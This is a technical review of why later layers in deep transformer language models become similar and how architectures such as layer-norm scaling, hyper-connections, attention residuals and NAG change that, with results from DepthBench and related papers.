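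In practice, training causes much of the growth in variance. In a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, the variance in deep layers rose sharply after about 2,000 training steps and reached about 175 in the last layer, while early layers stayed fairly steady. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that the last layer's variance is also higher in models with more layers but the same width.

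Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they applied normalisation. One used post-layer normalisation, which rescales the state after each addition and so stops it from growing. Its early layers were similar and easy to remove, while its late layers were distinct and important. The other model, which used pre-layer normalisation, showed the reverse. This is direct evidence that the placement of normalisation helps determine where similar layers appear.

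### Scaling down the input of later layers

Sun and colleagues' remedy, layer-norm scaling, multiplies each layer's normalised input by $1/\sqrt{l}$. It kept the variance in the 12-layer model to about 25. Perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76 at 130 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 at 1 billion. Neighbouring states also became less alike, and removing deep layers did more damage. The paper reports angular distances above 0.6 between most neighbouring layers. Taken literally, these are angles of over 108 degrees, so the plotted values may be on a different scale.

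By itself, the remedy's scaling should make late layers more similar, because a smaller input tends to produce a smaller update. If updates shrink as $1/\sqrt{l}$, layer 32 in the baseline of unrelated updates turns the state by about 5 degrees, compared with 10 degrees without scaling. Any reduction in similarity must therefore come from what the layers learn, perhaps because late weights can grow without making the state explode.

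Later tests of layer-norm scaling were less favourable. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), Kapl, Angelis and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens. The model with layer-norm scaling had a loss of 1.97, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary model. It also had a lower depth score, Csordás and colleagues' measure of how far into the network the layers with the most effect on later tokens are. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with layer-norm scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas models with ordinary pre-layer normalisation kept improving up to 256.

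### Several residual streams

Other designs change the running sum itself. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replace the single residual stream with $n$ parallel ones, usually four. If the rows of $H_l$ are the streams, a layer computes

$$H_{l+1} = M_l H_l + b_l\,F_l\big(\mathrm{norm}(a_l^{\top}H_l)\big)$$

The weights $a_l$ control how much the layer reads from each stream, the weights $b_l$ control how much it writes to each, and the matrix $M_l$ controls how the streams mix. The model learns all three and can adjust them for each token. In practice, attention and the feed-forward network each have their own $a_l$, $b_l$ and $M_l$.

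A 1-billion-parameter model with one stream had a slightly higher loss than the ordinary version (2.819 against 2.811), but with four streams the loss fell to 2.781. The inputs to neighbouring layers also had a clearly lower cosine similarity, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that each layer has more impact.

The cosine could also fall because successive layers read different streams. If one stream holds (1, 0), another holds (0, 1), and layers read them in turn, neighbouring inputs are perpendicular even if every layer's update is zero. *Frac-Connections* (2025), which splits the hidden state into parts instead of adding full-length streams, found similarities intermediate between those of hyper-connections and the ordinary design. It ranks the three designs' representational capacity accordingly, but the same objection applies to that ranking.

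Unrestricted mixing can amplify the streams as they pass through many layers. A constrained version called mHC prevents this by making every entry of $M_l$ non-negative and every row and column sum to approximately 1. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that the learned matrices in a 28-layer model hardly mixed the streams, and suggested that this may be why mHC trains stably.

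Weak mixing at each step can still merge the streams over the whole network. If two streams exchange 5 per cent of their contents at each step, the difference between them shrinks by a tenth each time. After 56 steps (two for each of 28 layers), only 0.3 per cent of the difference is left.

### Attention over earlier layers

Attention residuals, introduced by Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each layer choose among earlier results instead of receiving their sum. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, the input to layer $l$ is

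$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} w_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad w_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(v_j)\big)}$$

Here $v_0$ is the token's embedding, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers, and $q_l$ is a learned vector for layer $l$. The usual implementation treats attention and feed-forward outputs as separate items. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so each layer's input is a weighted average and doesn't grow just because there are more layers. A layer can also give almost no weight to an earlier result that an ordinary layer would have to cancel.

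Kimi Team found that this made the size of the outputs and gradients more even across depth in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Scores improved on every task tested.

Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory. Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Residuals* explains Block AttnRes, a version that uses less memory because it adds outputs together as usual within a group of layers and stores only one sum per group. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses Block AttnRes with groups of four layers.

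### Separating direction from length

Figliolia and Millidge keep a single stream but store its length separately. Their norm-agnostic network, NAG, removes the part of each update that lies along the current state and rescales the rest to the same standard length as the state. If $\bar h_l$ is the rescaled state and $u_l$ the rescaled update, the next state is

$$\bar h_{l+1} = \frac{\bar h_l + g_l u_l}{\sqrt{1+g_l^2}}$$

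The state therefore turns by $\arctan g_l$, whatever its original length. The network learns a maximum for $g_l$ at each layer and can reduce it for individual tokens. The stored length affects only how confident the final prediction is.

At the start of training, the maximum was $1/\sqrt{l}$, which reproduces the shrinking turns of a running sum. After training, the average $g_l$ was nearly the same at every layer, even though the networks could have kept the later turns small. The total turning across layers grew roughly in proportion to depth, whereas it grew more slowly in ordinary models.

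Figliolia and Millidge compared models of 18 to 40 layers with equal numbers of parameters. NAG had a lower training loss at every depth, and its advantage was largest at 40 layers. With NAG, accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 50.8 to 51.7 per cent at 18 layers and from 51.5 to 53.4 per cent at 40. NAG also centres each update and adds learned gates, so controlling the turn may not explain the whole gain.

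### Ten designs at a fixed size

Studies of individual designs are hard to compare because they use different models and training data. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained ten designs, each with about 400 million parameters, on the same web text. They varied the shape from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones and tuned the learning rate for each design. The task was next-token prediction, with further tests on code, science and maths. The table covers the models with 16 to 32 layers.

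| Design | Late hidden states | Loss as layers increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-layer normalisation | Increasingly similar | Rises from 2.759 to 2.782 |
| Four other normalisation schemes, including layer-norm scaling | Increasingly similar | Little or no consistent gain |
| MoDA, whose attention can also read earlier layers | Change smoothly | Little or no consistent gain |
| mHC | Moderate layer-specific changes | Lowest at 24 layers |
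| Block AttnRes | Similar within groups, with sharp changes between them | Lowest at 20 layers (2.715), then 2.730 at 32 |
| Full attention residuals | Strong layer-specific changes | Falls from 2.751 to 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | Strong layer-specific changes | Falls from 2.729 to 2.699 |

With hyper-connections and full attention residuals, the loss kept falling with depth up to 70 layers. At 1.6 billion parameters, models with full attention residuals still benefited from more depth, but those with hyper-connections showed no clear gain. Wang and colleagues think hyper-connections may need finer tuning at that size.

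Extra depth explains only part of the advantage of hyper-connections. At 32 layers, their loss is 0.060 below the best ordinary model's, but half of that gap already exists at 16 layers. Block AttnRes with 20 layers also slightly outperforms full attention residuals with 32.

The researchers also skipped and swapped layers in the last three-quarters of the 32-layer models. Skipping a layer changed a later layer's update by more than 45 per cent of its length in about 1 per cent of pairs in the ordinary model, 7 per cent with hyper-connections and 16 per cent with full attention residuals. Swapping two layers changed the loss by more than 15 per cent for 8, 35 and 46 per cent of pairs in the same three models. These layers therefore depend more on one another and on their order in the two newer designs than in the ordinary model.

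The similarity maps are harder to compare. For hyper-connections, Wang and colleagues joined the four streams into one long vector, and for attention residuals they used the mixture that each layer reads. Two mixtures can differ because their weights differ, even if the latest layer added little. The models in the maps were also trained with a learning rate too low for layer-norm scaling, and the researchers found that learning rate affects the measured similarity.

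In Block AttnRes, the similarity between layers changes sharply where the model stores one sum and starts the next, so these changes result from the design, like those between resolution stages in image networks.

Wang and colleagues also looked for reasons why the two designs that use fewer resources or are more constrained gain less from depth. In Block AttnRes, layers before the first stored sum gave almost no weight to the running sum, so their input was mostly the embedding rather than each other's results. They report that this affects about a quarter of the 32-layer network. In mHC, repeated mixing made the streams nearly alike. The combined mixing effectively preserved only 1.4 to 1.7 of four possible independent directions, compared with 2.5 to 2.8 for unconstrained hyper-connections.

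### Similarity and use of depth can change separately

mHC and Block AttnRes did not keep improving as layers were added, although their states changed more unevenly than those of the ordinary model, so low similarity is not enough for good use of depth. Less similar states also don't make individual layers indispensable. With hyper-connections, deleting a single late layer usually reduced accuracy on easy science questions only modestly, much as in the ordinary model.

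Models can also improve without their layers becoming less similar. Razzhigaev and colleagues' small language models scored better after training with a penalty that pushed neighbouring states closer together. In Jacobs and colleagues' vision transformers, switching off layers at random during training raised both similarity and accuracy. These experiments changed similarity without redesigning the residual stream, so they are better evidence against a simple causal link between similarity and performance than comparisons between architectures are.

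Kapl and colleagues grew a model during training, and its layers became more repetitive in their weights and functions. They began with four layers and repeatedly inserted copies of four middle layers, training between insertions, until the model had 24. The copies could change after each insertion. With the better of their two methods, the grown 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same loss as an ordinary one (1.96) but scored higher on maths word problems (18.6 against 13.8) and on a set of simple reasoning tasks (47.3 against 34.8). It also took less computation to train.

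Growing the model gave different groups of four layers similar weights, whereas in the ordinary model the groups' weights had almost nothing in common. With the first of the two growing methods, which the paper examined most closely, swapping whole groups in the middle of the model did much less damage than in the ordinary model, but reversing the order of layers across a group boundary did serious damage. Each group seems to repeat a short sequence of steps, with its third layer drawing on nearly all the results before it.

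Yet the grown models used their late layers more. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model's predictions reached their final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' predictions kept improving to the last layer. Groups of layers can evidently be both useful and partly interchangeable, although DepthBench treats sensitivity to swaps as a sign that late layers do useful work.

Layer-norm scaling gave the opposite combination of results in the same study. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on the simple reasoning tasks from 34.8 to 44.4, even though the model used its late layers less. The model's score on maths word problems fell from 13.8 to 11.0.

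One explanation for the DepthBench results is that late layers benefit from access to the outputs of specific earlier layers, and lower similarity is a side effect. Researchers could test this by training hyper-connections with a penalty that keeps the inputs to neighbouring layers similar. If the benefit of depth remained, low similarity could not be its cause.

### What similar layers are good for

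The main advantage of pre-layer normalisation is that its long residual sum gives training signals a direct route back to early layers. Post-layer normalisation makes late layers more distinct, but it can prevent the network from learning. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the post-layer version had a perplexity of 26.95 at 130 million parameters, close to the pre-layer version's 26.73. At 250 million parameters and above, the post-layer version failed to train, with perplexities over 1,300.

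Less similar layers don't always make training unstable. Zhu and colleagues saw no sudden jumps in loss when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections, whereas the ordinary model had frequent ones. But in DepthBench, gradients exploded in one 500-million-parameter model with hyper-connections.

Similar layers also make a network easier to shorten after training. Skipping late layers reduced accuracy considerably more in Kapl and colleagues' grown models than in the ordinary one. Models with full attention residuals were also sensitive to deletions across more of the network, including the last layer. A model that uses its depth better may therefore have fewer layers that can be removed without much loss.

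In DepthBench, going from 16 to 70 layers with the same number of parameters raised the computation needed to read a 4,096-token text by nearly half. The added depth also more than doubled the memory needed to store attention's keys and values, the records of earlier tokens that attention uses. Hyper-connections took the most processor time, and full attention residuals had the highest peak memory use.
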